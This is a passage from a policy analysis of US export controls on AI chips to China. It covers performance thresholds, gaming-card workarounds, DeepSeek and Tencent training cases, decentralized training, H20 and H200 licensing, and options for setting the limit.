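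The table shows the position for a buyer in China after these changes.

| Card | TPP | Memory | American rules | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 16 GB | no licence | none reported |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | no licence | customs ban reported, May 2026 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 GB | advance notice, no distributors | not officially on sale |
| RTX Pro 6000, workstation edition | 8,000 | 96 GB | advance notice, if BIS accepts the stated purpose | not officially on sale |
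| RTX Pro 6000, server edition | about 7,500 | 96 GB | ordinary licence | not officially on sale |

The two versions of the RTX Pro 6000 use the same die and have the same amount of memory, so a reviewer at BIS would have to tell them apart largely by their cooling and sales material.

Chinese gamers lost the most from China's May ban on the V2, since the RTX 5080 is now the best card they can officially buy. American rules had still allowed them the V2, which plays games nearly as well as the RTX 5090. Telepolis expects some of the remaining stock to reach buyers through unofficial channels, because Nvidia made the card for China and cannot easily sell it elsewhere.

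Demand for the restricted products has continued. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in June that Chinese black-market prices for Nvidia's current generation, from RTX cards to complete DGX servers, had reached twice the original cost. The highest price was $1.1 million, presumably for a server. These prices suggest that the restrictions on both sides have made the hardware scarce without cutting off supply.

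## Could frontier models be trained on chips the rules let through?

Chinese companies have at various times been able to buy three kinds of useful AI hardware without a licence: the H800 until October 2023, the H20 until April 2025, and gaming cards with a TPP just under 4,800. To train a frontier model, a buyer would have to make thousands of these chips work as one machine.

### Memory, links, failures and power

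Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. For every weight, the chips also store the gradient used to adjust it and a record of past adjustments. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight with the usual method. A model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, therefore needs 128 gigabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24. A trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s or nearly 670 RTX 4090s. The chips must also keep intermediate results, called activations, until they have calculated the gradients. For the 8-billion-weight model, a single text of 16,000 tokens produces 68 gigabytes of activations.

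Engineers can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at 90% of the memory activations take up, but the method requires a third more computation. Engineers can also move data to the server's ordinary memory or spread the model over more cards, but then the cards have to exchange more data. An RTX 4090 does this at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for an A100. In one earlier experiment that Luo, Gao and colleagues cite, gaming cards spent about 70% of their training time on communication.

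A pipeline works better over slow links. Each card handles a few consecutive layers of the model and passes only its results to the next card, but cards sit idle while they wait for one another. Sun and colleagues shortened the wait by cutting each training text into slices, then compared 64 RTX 4090s with 32 A100s. On a Llama model with 13 billion weights, a training step took 5.9 seconds on the gaming cards and 6.1 seconds on the A100s. So two RTX 4090s did about the work of one A100, although the RTX 4090 is slightly faster on paper.

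The gaming cards' lower efficiency seems to come from how they do arithmetic rather than from their slow links. To keep rounding errors from building up, the team added up its 16-bit products in 32-bit form, which halves the RTX 4090's speed. The gaming cards ran at 70% of that halved peak, about the same efficiency as the A100s. The RTX 5090 has the same limit, which Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) call artificial in *Puro-2B*. TPP counts the faster mode, so the RTX 4090's score of 5,300 is about double what it would be in the mode the team used for training.

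Hardware failures matter more as a cluster grows, because one dead card can stop the whole run until the operators restart it from a saved copy. A cluster of a thousand A100s has a failure about once every 12 hours, according to Sun and colleagues, who expect a thousand RTX 4090s to lose less than 5% of their time to failures. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of cards, a cluster of 30,000 would stop every 24 minutes, and each recovery takes a few minutes. The 12-hour figure comes from the log of a single Meta model, so a good operator might do better.

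The extra electricity that consumer chips use matters less than their lower price. Two RTX 4090s draw 900 watts and the A100 they replace draws 400, but Sun and colleagues calculate that the A100's lower electricity bill would take about 24 years to make up for its higher price. The buyer still needs a site with enough power.

### Matching 10,000 H100s

An H100 has about three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, so 30,000 of the gaming cards have about the same total TPP as 10,000 H100s. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times faster than consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025. To match 10,000 H100s at training, a buyer would need about 30,000 RTX 4090s if that estimate already includes the difference in TPP, or about 90,000 if the slowdown is additional.

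| | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 RTX 4090s | 90,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 800 TB | 720 TB | 2,160 TB |
| Power, chips or cards only | 7 MW | 13.5 MW | 40.5 MW |
| Servers with eight cards each | 1,250 | 3,750 | 11,250 |
| Rough cost | $400 million | $110 million | $340 million |
| Time between failures | 72 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |

The costs assume $40,000 per H100, excluding servers, and $30,000 for a server with eight RTX 4090s. The H100 price comes from Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog essay, and the RTX 4090 server price comes from Sun and colleagues. The failure times all use the A100's failure rate.

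Sun and colleagues' results suggest a number in between, about 63,000 cards. They needed two RTX 4090s per A100, and an H100 has 3.2 times the TPP of an A100. Using instead the 4090D, which needs no licence, would take 12% more cards.

A rich company could manage all of this, but 10,000 H100s is a modest target. The American company xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 of them. By the same arithmetic, matching that would take between 300,000 and 900,000 gaming cards. I would not put much weight on the failure row at that size, but a run that stops every few minutes would make little progress.

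Published gaming-card clusters are far smaller. Luo, Cui and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion weights on RTX 5090s, using 24 cards for ten days and then 96 cards for a week. The compute cost about $6,900, not counting failed runs, data preparation or staff, and the model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, but the team modified it, raising the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes a second. A competent university group can evidently get around software locks of this kind.

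When the team went from 24 cards to 96, the speed of each card fell by a fifth, from 238 to 192 trillion operations a second. The whole run used about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/600 of the 10^25 that counts as modest for a frontier model. The 96 cards would need 17 years to reach 10^25. About 6,600 cards could do it in three months, but only if efficiency stopped falling as the cluster and the model grew, which is unlikely.

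A buyer with weak chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. The buyer could stretch a three-month run to nine months, but could not extend a run that already takes nine.

### The IAPS stockpile

IAPS simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035, and interviewed specialists in distributed computing about how well the cards would work. In its baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking tighter American rules. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and export policy on gaming cards doesn't change much. In a second scenario, the buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS treats that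 as an upper bound, since BIS would almost certainly react. In the third, enforcement is stricter, so the buyers get fewer cards legally and also have to turn to illegal trade.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. Gaming cards are attractive because they offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre GPUs. But IAPS expected the speed advantage of data-centre GPUs to grow from three times in 2025 to five times in 2035. If that advantage comes on top of the difference in theoretical performance, it cancels much of the gaming cards' price advantage now and probably all of it by 2035.

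IAPS judged that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and within five years to train a model with as much computing power as it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If these were A100s, as is widely believed, they were equivalent to 50,000 RTX 4090s by Sun and colleagues' ratio, so IAPS's claim about GPT-4 holds up. IAPS did not expect the stockpile to keep China level with the frontier. It estimated that the stockpile would provide at most a fifth of the computing power it forecast from China's own AI chips.

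There seems to be no public count of gaming cards in Chinese data centres, so nobody can check the forecast of card numbers directly. But IAPS said the outcome would depend on whether Chinese companies had better options, and they did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers alone brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. That would put the total at around 2 million H100s. A million RTX 4090s would add 17% to it at their rated speed, or about 6% after a threefold slowdown.

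Chinese chips now also outperform gaming cards. IAPS expected them to perform about as well as high-end consumer GPUs, but Huawei's Ascend 910C scores roughly 12,000 TPP, more than twice the RTX 4090's score. The problem is the number of chips available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

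The three scenarios vary American policy and the buyers' budget. None of them has China blocking gaming cards, as its customs reportedly did with the RTX 5090D V2 in May 2026. That makes a large legal stockpile less likely than IAPS thought, at least while the ban lasts.

### DeepSeek's H800s

The best-known example of a strong model trained on permitted chips is V3, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It was trained in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed because their links to other chips were slow. V3's technical report states that the final training run alone took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at rental prices. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

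The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so DeepSeek lost no calculation speed, but it had to work around the chip's slower links. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage traffic between servers, and scheduled training so that communication for one batch overlapped with calculation for another. This took skill but slowed training only a little.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 limits allowed but the 2023 limits cover. V3 is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 limits could not prevent frontier training, but little evidence about the 2023 limits. Under the 2023 limits, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to do the same computation in the same time, or 6,900 4090Ds in theory and perhaps 20,000 in practice. Using that many chips would be awkward but not prohibitive, which gives some reason to doubt the 2023 limits too.

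V3 also used much less computing power than the largest American models of its time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Such efficiency narrows the gap at a given moment, but a richer competitor can copy the methods, and DeepSeek published most of them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that money had never been its problem and that bans on chip shipments were.

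### Tencent and the H20

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued against the 2023 limits in *Whack-a-Chip* and called hardware controls futile in its subtitle. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that China's Tencent released in November 2024. It matched or beat leading open models such as Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks.

The analysis used the settings in Tencent's published training code to rule out chips, without any new training runs. The code calls a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, and it uses a 16-bit number format from Google that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020. It also turns on direct transfers between servers, which Nvidia officially supports only on data-centre chips. This leaves a handful of data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and the H20, and the settings don't distinguish between them. The H20 identification comes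 from Tencent's own notes on the project.

Tencent had a motive to name a legal chip, but it had named A100s in the notes to an earlier image model, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding much. Gupta and colleagues found no H20s for rent at any of the ten cloud companies they checked, which suggests Tencent owned the chips.

The paper's argument that the controls are therefore futile is weaker. The paper credits Tencent's success to mixtures of experts, low-precision numbers and software that splits a model across many chips. American companies use all three methods too, and these improve the H100's performance as well as the H20's. The paper also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure from a news article. By TPP it is 15%. The H20's fast memory makes up some of the difference when running models, but much less in training. Without the number of chips or the length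 of the run, it isn't possible to work out how much extra Tencent paid for using H20s.

The paper does establish that a large company could train a good model on chips just below the 2023 line. The number of chips shipped made this more serious. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counts over a million accelerators designed for China and shipped legally, including H20s and similar chips from AMD and Intel. A million H20s have the same total TPP as 150,000 H100s, several times what was needed to train GPT-4, though Chinese companies surely used many of them to serve customers.

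Gupta and colleagues suggest that the American government itself train models on constrained hardware to learn how far a rival could get. That is sensible regardless of the paper's other claims. The results may matter less if BIS grants many H200 licences under its January 2026 policy, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy could cut the gap between the best American chip and the best one available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

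### Training over slow connections

Developers can also work around slow links by using them less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the groups average their changes.

Training over slow connections lowers the model's quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested this with eight groups and connections of 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a home internet line. It reports perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

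| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

When groups of chips exchange updates often, the chips sit idle for most of the run, while rare exchanges keep them busy but produce a clearly worse model. The paper's own method, in which groups swap some updates without stopping to wait, finishes faster with a small loss in quality.

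Volunteers have nevertheless trained fairly large models over the internet. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and Consilience 40 billion. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained in a run that anyone could join. It was competitive with models of similar size that companies had trained in single data centres, though the comparison is loose because the models differed in data and amount of training.

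These projects are still a long way from frontier training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest earlier ones, including Consilience, used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the same ratio for the largest successful run to date. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Ege Erdil said that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier runs, but he thought several small data centres might manage them.

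Developers of several frontier models, including Google's Gemini, have already combined computing power from more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The reason is often electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a company could build sites near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and run the sites as one cluster.

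DiLoCo solves only part of the problem for a buyer of weak chips. It eases the demands on links between groups, but the cards inside a group must still exchange data constantly, and for a trillion-weight model each group would need hundreds of RTX 4090s just to hold one copy. It could help with failures, because a failed card need not stop the other groups. Google researchers are working on this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Spreading a large cluster across distant sites also makes it harder to spot, which matters more for rules about customers than for rules about chips.

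### Models that need only a few cards

These obstacles are smaller for smaller training runs. CNAS told BIS in 2024 that training a cutting-edge general model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but a leading specialised model takes tens to hundreds. CNAS's examples of specialised models include ones for writing code, predicting protein sequences and steering robots. Some of these are close to uses on BIS's list of concerns, such as target recognition and autonomous weapons.

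Some useful models can be trained on a single card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours, for about $49 of computing time. Comparable models cost $2,000 to $5,000 to train. The gaming card was twice as fast on this job as Nvidia's A40, a data-centre card from 2020. The A40 has twice the memory, but the model used only about 15 gigabytes. A card a tenth as fast as the RTX 4090 would finish in about two months.

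Adapting an existing model costs less than training one, and Chinese companies publish many strong models that anyone can download. Luo, Gao and colleagues adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights, on a single server with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. They kept most of the data in the server's ordinary memory and trained only a small set of added weights. Across the models they tested, the gaming cards reached at least 76% of the speed that existing software gets from A800s, the data-centre chips that BIS restricted in 2023.

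If BIS lowered the limit for gaming cards from 4,800 to 1,600 to stop such work, it would restrict the RTX 2080 Ti, which gamers bought in 2018. A buyer could still match 100 H100s, on paper, with about 1,000 cards just below the new limit, an ordinary order for a chain of internet cafés.

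## How high should the threshold be set?

The limit affects how much computing power Chinese developers can buy and how much business American chipmakers lose. Washington lowered the limit for data-centre chips once and raised it twice between April 2025 and January 2026, so there is now some evidence on both effects.

### The H20, restricted and released

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with comparable memory or link speed, to China. The H20 was still below the published thresholds, which had not changed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

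The restriction lasted about three months. According to Wccftech, Nvidia applied again in July and said officials had assured it of prompt approval. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in DeepSeek's rise. Officials began issuing licences that month, and in August the Trump administration announced it would take 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earned from such sales. By the end of August the administration had published no regulation to collect the money, and Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

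The licences did not bring the customers back. H20 sales were about $50 million in the following quarter, and the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never arrived, according to the software firm VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, which attributes this to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on remarks by Huawei's Eric Xu, adds that the H20 ban had alarmed Beijing, which began pushing companies towards Chinese chips while Nvidia waited for permission to sell. A lower limit can therefore have lasting effects even if the government soon reverses it, because buyers learn that their supply can stop suddenly.

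### The January 2026 limit

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS set out the terms in its January rule. It reviews licence applications for China and Macau case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

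The United States now has two limits for data-centre chips going to China. Exporters need a licence for chips above the lower limit, set in 3A090, and have little chance of getting one for chips above the higher limit. The figures below are rounded and come from manufacturers' specifications or, for Huawei, from common estimates.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for export to China |
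|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 | none (Chinese chip) |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumed denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | presumed denial |

The limits are just above the MI325X's scores, so BIS seems to have chosen two products and set them to include both. The new TPP limit is almost nine times the H20's TPP.

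### The volume cap and customer checks

BIS also capped the quantity of exports. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the chips an exporter sends to China and Macau may have no more than half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since its launch. A company therefore cannot design a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero. According to the rule's summary, the policy also covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

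As worded, the cap applies to each product separately, so H100s and H200s would have separate allowances. It also counts all sales since launch, so each allowance is a single total that stops growing when American customers move on to newer chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, cites an estimate of just under a million H200s for China.

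An exporter may not let Chinese orders delay American ones, or use foundry capacity for them that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 on the same generation of process as Nvidia's B200 and B300. When that capacity is sold out, an exporter could hardly order new H200s for China without displacing other chips, so these conditions are easiest to meet with chips that already exist.

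The customer checks are mostly paperwork. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no listed company is involved. It tells BIS how the buyer will screen remote users, which intended cloud customers are from China and seven other countries, and how the building is physically secured. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing an open model trained on licensed H200s.

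The required laboratory tests identify the chips but don't show where they go. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found its listed office near Beijing empty, and corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front. Tang and Tran had warned in February that officials would struggle to verify how chips are used inside China.

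The government collects 25% on these chips through a tariff. Most of them are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing, so customs can collect the tariff before the chips go on to China. Several news reports say the January rule gives the government 25% of the revenue, but its text contains no such charge.

### From licence to delivery

Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centres than Washington approved.

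| Stage | H200s and similar chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the Commerce Department in the same period | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Received by several large internet companies | about 10,000 H200s each |

The first two figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, as reported by Goel in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, while the other three got everything they requested. The reports do not separate the remaining 2.5 million into chips the department refused and chips still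 awaiting a decision.

The committee complained that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. That is true of the current list, but Business Today points out that the Pentagon did not formally relist Alibaba, Baidu and BYD until June, after the approvals. Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, accounts for about 17%.

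Beijing was the next obstacle. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. In August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), China admitted the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. This requirement is hard to reconcile with American policy. The policy favours only chips going to users located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would still face presumed denial. Hong Kong may be the obvious place that satisfies both governments, because it is outside the mainland and American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020.

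The Hong Kong stockpile figure comes from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ended 25 October and under 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter before, so they total less than $3.4 billion. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost $12 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold, or some came through other sellers. The figure could also be too high.

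In November Nvidia stopped all shipments of licensed chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was temporary.

### Does revenue from China pay for research?

The chip industry usually argues for a higher limit by saying that sales in China pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, so a strict limit weakens the firms it is meant to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the same argument.

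Nvidia's recent results do not support this. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, more than double the year before, while selling very little to China. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At its usual margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $1.8 billion on $2.4 billion of Chinese sales, so losing those sales would hardly force it to cut research.

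Nvidia has also been selling nearly everything it can make, so it can usually find other buyers for chips that cannot go to China. It even sold some of the H20 stock from 2025 elsewhere, which added $180 million to its results. Nvidia's forecast of $108 billion for the October quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, and the company would have beaten that forecast by more than $5 billion without the Chinese sales.

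The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell. In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the company's current annual rate of sales. The argument also applies better to companies like Intel, which relies more on China and has much less profit to spare.

### Do sales keep China on American technology?

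The industry also argues that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them. Most AI software was built around CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and switching to another chip means rewriting or retesting a lot of code. By this reasoning, a strict limit pushes developers to do that work and gives Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Kessler defended the January rule partly on these grounds, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

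Some of this has happened. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help other developers use them. Huawei's chip design arm says that leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, though it has an interest in saying so.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a workstation card that complies with the export rules, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the quantities requested. Buyers who expect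 rationing tend to inflate their orders, so the companies probably need fewer cards than they ordered.

Beijing now seems to limit Nvidia's sales more than the American threshold does. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They conclude that the H200 policy was not changing China's plan to replace American chips, and the stockpile in Hong Kong supports that conclusion. A higher American threshold would widen the range of chips that Chinese companies could ask their government to let them import, but it would not by itself make them dependent on American chips.

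### Would more American sales slow Huawei?

Huawei has certainly grown as Nvidia has shrunk in China. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026:

| Company | Accelerators shipped in China | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | up from just over 300,000 |
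| All companies | 2,008,000 | 100% | not given |

IDC's count of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips contradicts Huang's statement that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI market to effectively nothing. Very few of those chips can have been H200s, since deliveries had barely begun by July. IDC did not say which products they were or whether it had counted smuggled ones. Xu's claim that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China was not yet true in the first half of the year, although it may be now.

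Huawei's growth also began before the H20 restriction could have had much effect. Epoch AI estimates a little over 100,000 Ascends a quarter for 2024, and IDC's figures imply about 150,000 a quarter in early 2025 and 286,000 in early 2026. Growth sped up after Washington restricted the H20, which fits the industry's argument. The two sources may count chips differently, though.

Production capacity limits Huawei's sales more than competition from Nvidia does. Xu admits that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China. If it can already sell every Ascend it makes, letting in more H200s would not reduce its output much in the short run. Later, though, more H200s could lower the prices Huawei can charge and give software developers less reason to support its chips. Limits on chipmaking equipment probably slow Huawei more than Nvidia's permitted sales do.

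### What would a lower limit prevent?

The case for a lower limit is that H200s add to the computing power China can use for frontier training. Witnesses at a House hearing in January played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States, but warned that wider access to American chips could greatly help its AI and military plans, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

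The licensed quantities are large enough to justify concern. By TPP, 879,000 H200s would add more than 40% to the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. Tang and Tran wrote that the policy could bring in more than twice as many chips of comparable quality as Chinese factories would make in 2026. Huawei's shipments suggest a smaller gap between imports and domestic output. If every Ascend shipped in the first half of 2026 had matched the 910C, the total would equal about 430,000 H200s by TPP, or perhaps 860,000 over a full year. Some of these chips may still contain TSMC-made dies, so Chinese factories' output could be lower.

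Much less has arrived so far. Still, a single company could use 10,000 H200s to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about 12 days.

Beijing's choices suggest that these chips matter most for training. According to CNA, the technology news site The Information reported in July that officials were prepared to let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, while telling them to use Chinese chips for inference. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the same division of work. Beijing is trying to get rid of foreign chips, so it would have little reason to make that exception if Chinese chips trained models equally well.

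Model releases are much weaker evidence about where the threshold should be. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its strong open model Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.2 that December. Both came out when almost no new H20s or H200s were reaching China legally, but the companies could use chips they already owned and could rent or smuggle others. A model released soon after a restriction is little evidence of what the restriction will do a year or two later.

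Lowering the data-centre limit also moves demand to products that the purpose test does not class as data-centre chips. Suppose the RTX Pro 5500 scores just under 4,800, the most a workstation card can score without coming under 3A090. If Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of the three companies' orders, the companies will get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with the same total TPP as 45,000 to 90,000 H200s. The cards are intended mainly for inference, but using them for that frees better chips for training.

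### A fixed number

A fixed limit is easy for exporters to plan around and for customs officers to look up, but it tightens relative to new chips even if no one decides that it should. This has already happened to the January ceiling of 21,000, which was 38% of the B300's TPP when BIS set it. Nvidia has since begun shipping Rubin, which it advertises at 35 to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 140,000 to 200,000. The ceiling is now 10% to 15% of the best chip's TPP.

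Some people in Washington want a stricter fixed threshold. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 are sold to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Which chips that covers depends on how capability is measured. The RTX 5080, a gaming card sold freely in Chinese shops, is well ahead of the H20 on TPP, but the H20 has about four times the memory bandwidth. A threshold at the H20's level would therefore need the purpose test or a memory condition to spare gaming cards.

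Nvidia complains that fixed limits are out of date because they cover gaming products released almost half a decade ago (the RTX 4090). The complaint is reasonable for consumers who want to buy a 2022 graphics card in 2026, but it has less force for AI training, because an old chip can do as much arithmetic as it did when it was new.

### A limit that follows the best chip on sale

The government could instead set the limit as a share of the best chip on the market. American policy used to work roughly this way. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" to stay a couple of generations ahead, and now needed as large a lead as possible. The first AI chip rule followed three weeks later. The January 2026 policy partly returns to the earlier approach, since the H200 is two generations behind Rubin,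 but the rule's limits do not rise automatically.

An automatic rule would make the limit jump suddenly. If the limit were a quarter of the best chip's TPP, it would have been 14,000 while the B300 was the leader, which is below the H200's TPP. Using the lower figure for Rubin, the limit would have jumped to 35,000 as soon as Rubin went on sale, freeing the H200 and the MI325X from the limit and leaving the B200 just above it. A rival's access to chips would then depend on a company's launch schedule. Very fast 4-bit arithmetic also raises a chip's TPP, so a chip designed mainly for inference could raise the limit for chips used in training.

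This method preserves a ratio between the two sides, so it suits a government that wants to stay ahead much better than one worried about particular dangers. A model large enough to help someone design a weapon would be just as dangerous if American models were ten times larger.

### A limit that follows what rivals can make

A third possibility is to allow sales of any chip no better than those the rival makes for itself. The argument is that refusing to sell an equivalent chip costs American companies money and denies the buyer nothing. BIS already applies a version of this idea to some exports to advanced chip and supercomputer facilities, reviewing an application case by case if a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no American licence.

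By this test, the H200 was too powerful to export to China in January 2026, since its TPP is about a third higher than the Ascend 910C's. According to ServerNews, Huawei plans an Ascend 970 for 2028 with memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second, more than twice the limit in the January rule. If Huawei delivers it, the threshold would have to rise substantially.

The test doesn't account for quantity. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand in China, an imported chip no better than the 910C still adds to what Chinese developers have. A better test would allow only imports that were small relative to total Chinese production. BIS would then need reliable figures for Chinese output, but Huawei and IDC disagree even about whether Ascend outsells Nvidia. Huawei might also exaggerate its output to convince Washington that the controls had failed, or understate it to keep American competitors out.

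The January rule instead caps exports relative to American purchases, which exporters can document from their own sales records. That makes the cap easier to check, but the cap doesn't depend on how much computing power China already has. A cap of just under a million H200s would increase China's stock of computing power at the end of 2025 by almost half, and would add proportionately less each year as Chinese production grew.

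## How do end-use rules work, and what must an exporter know?

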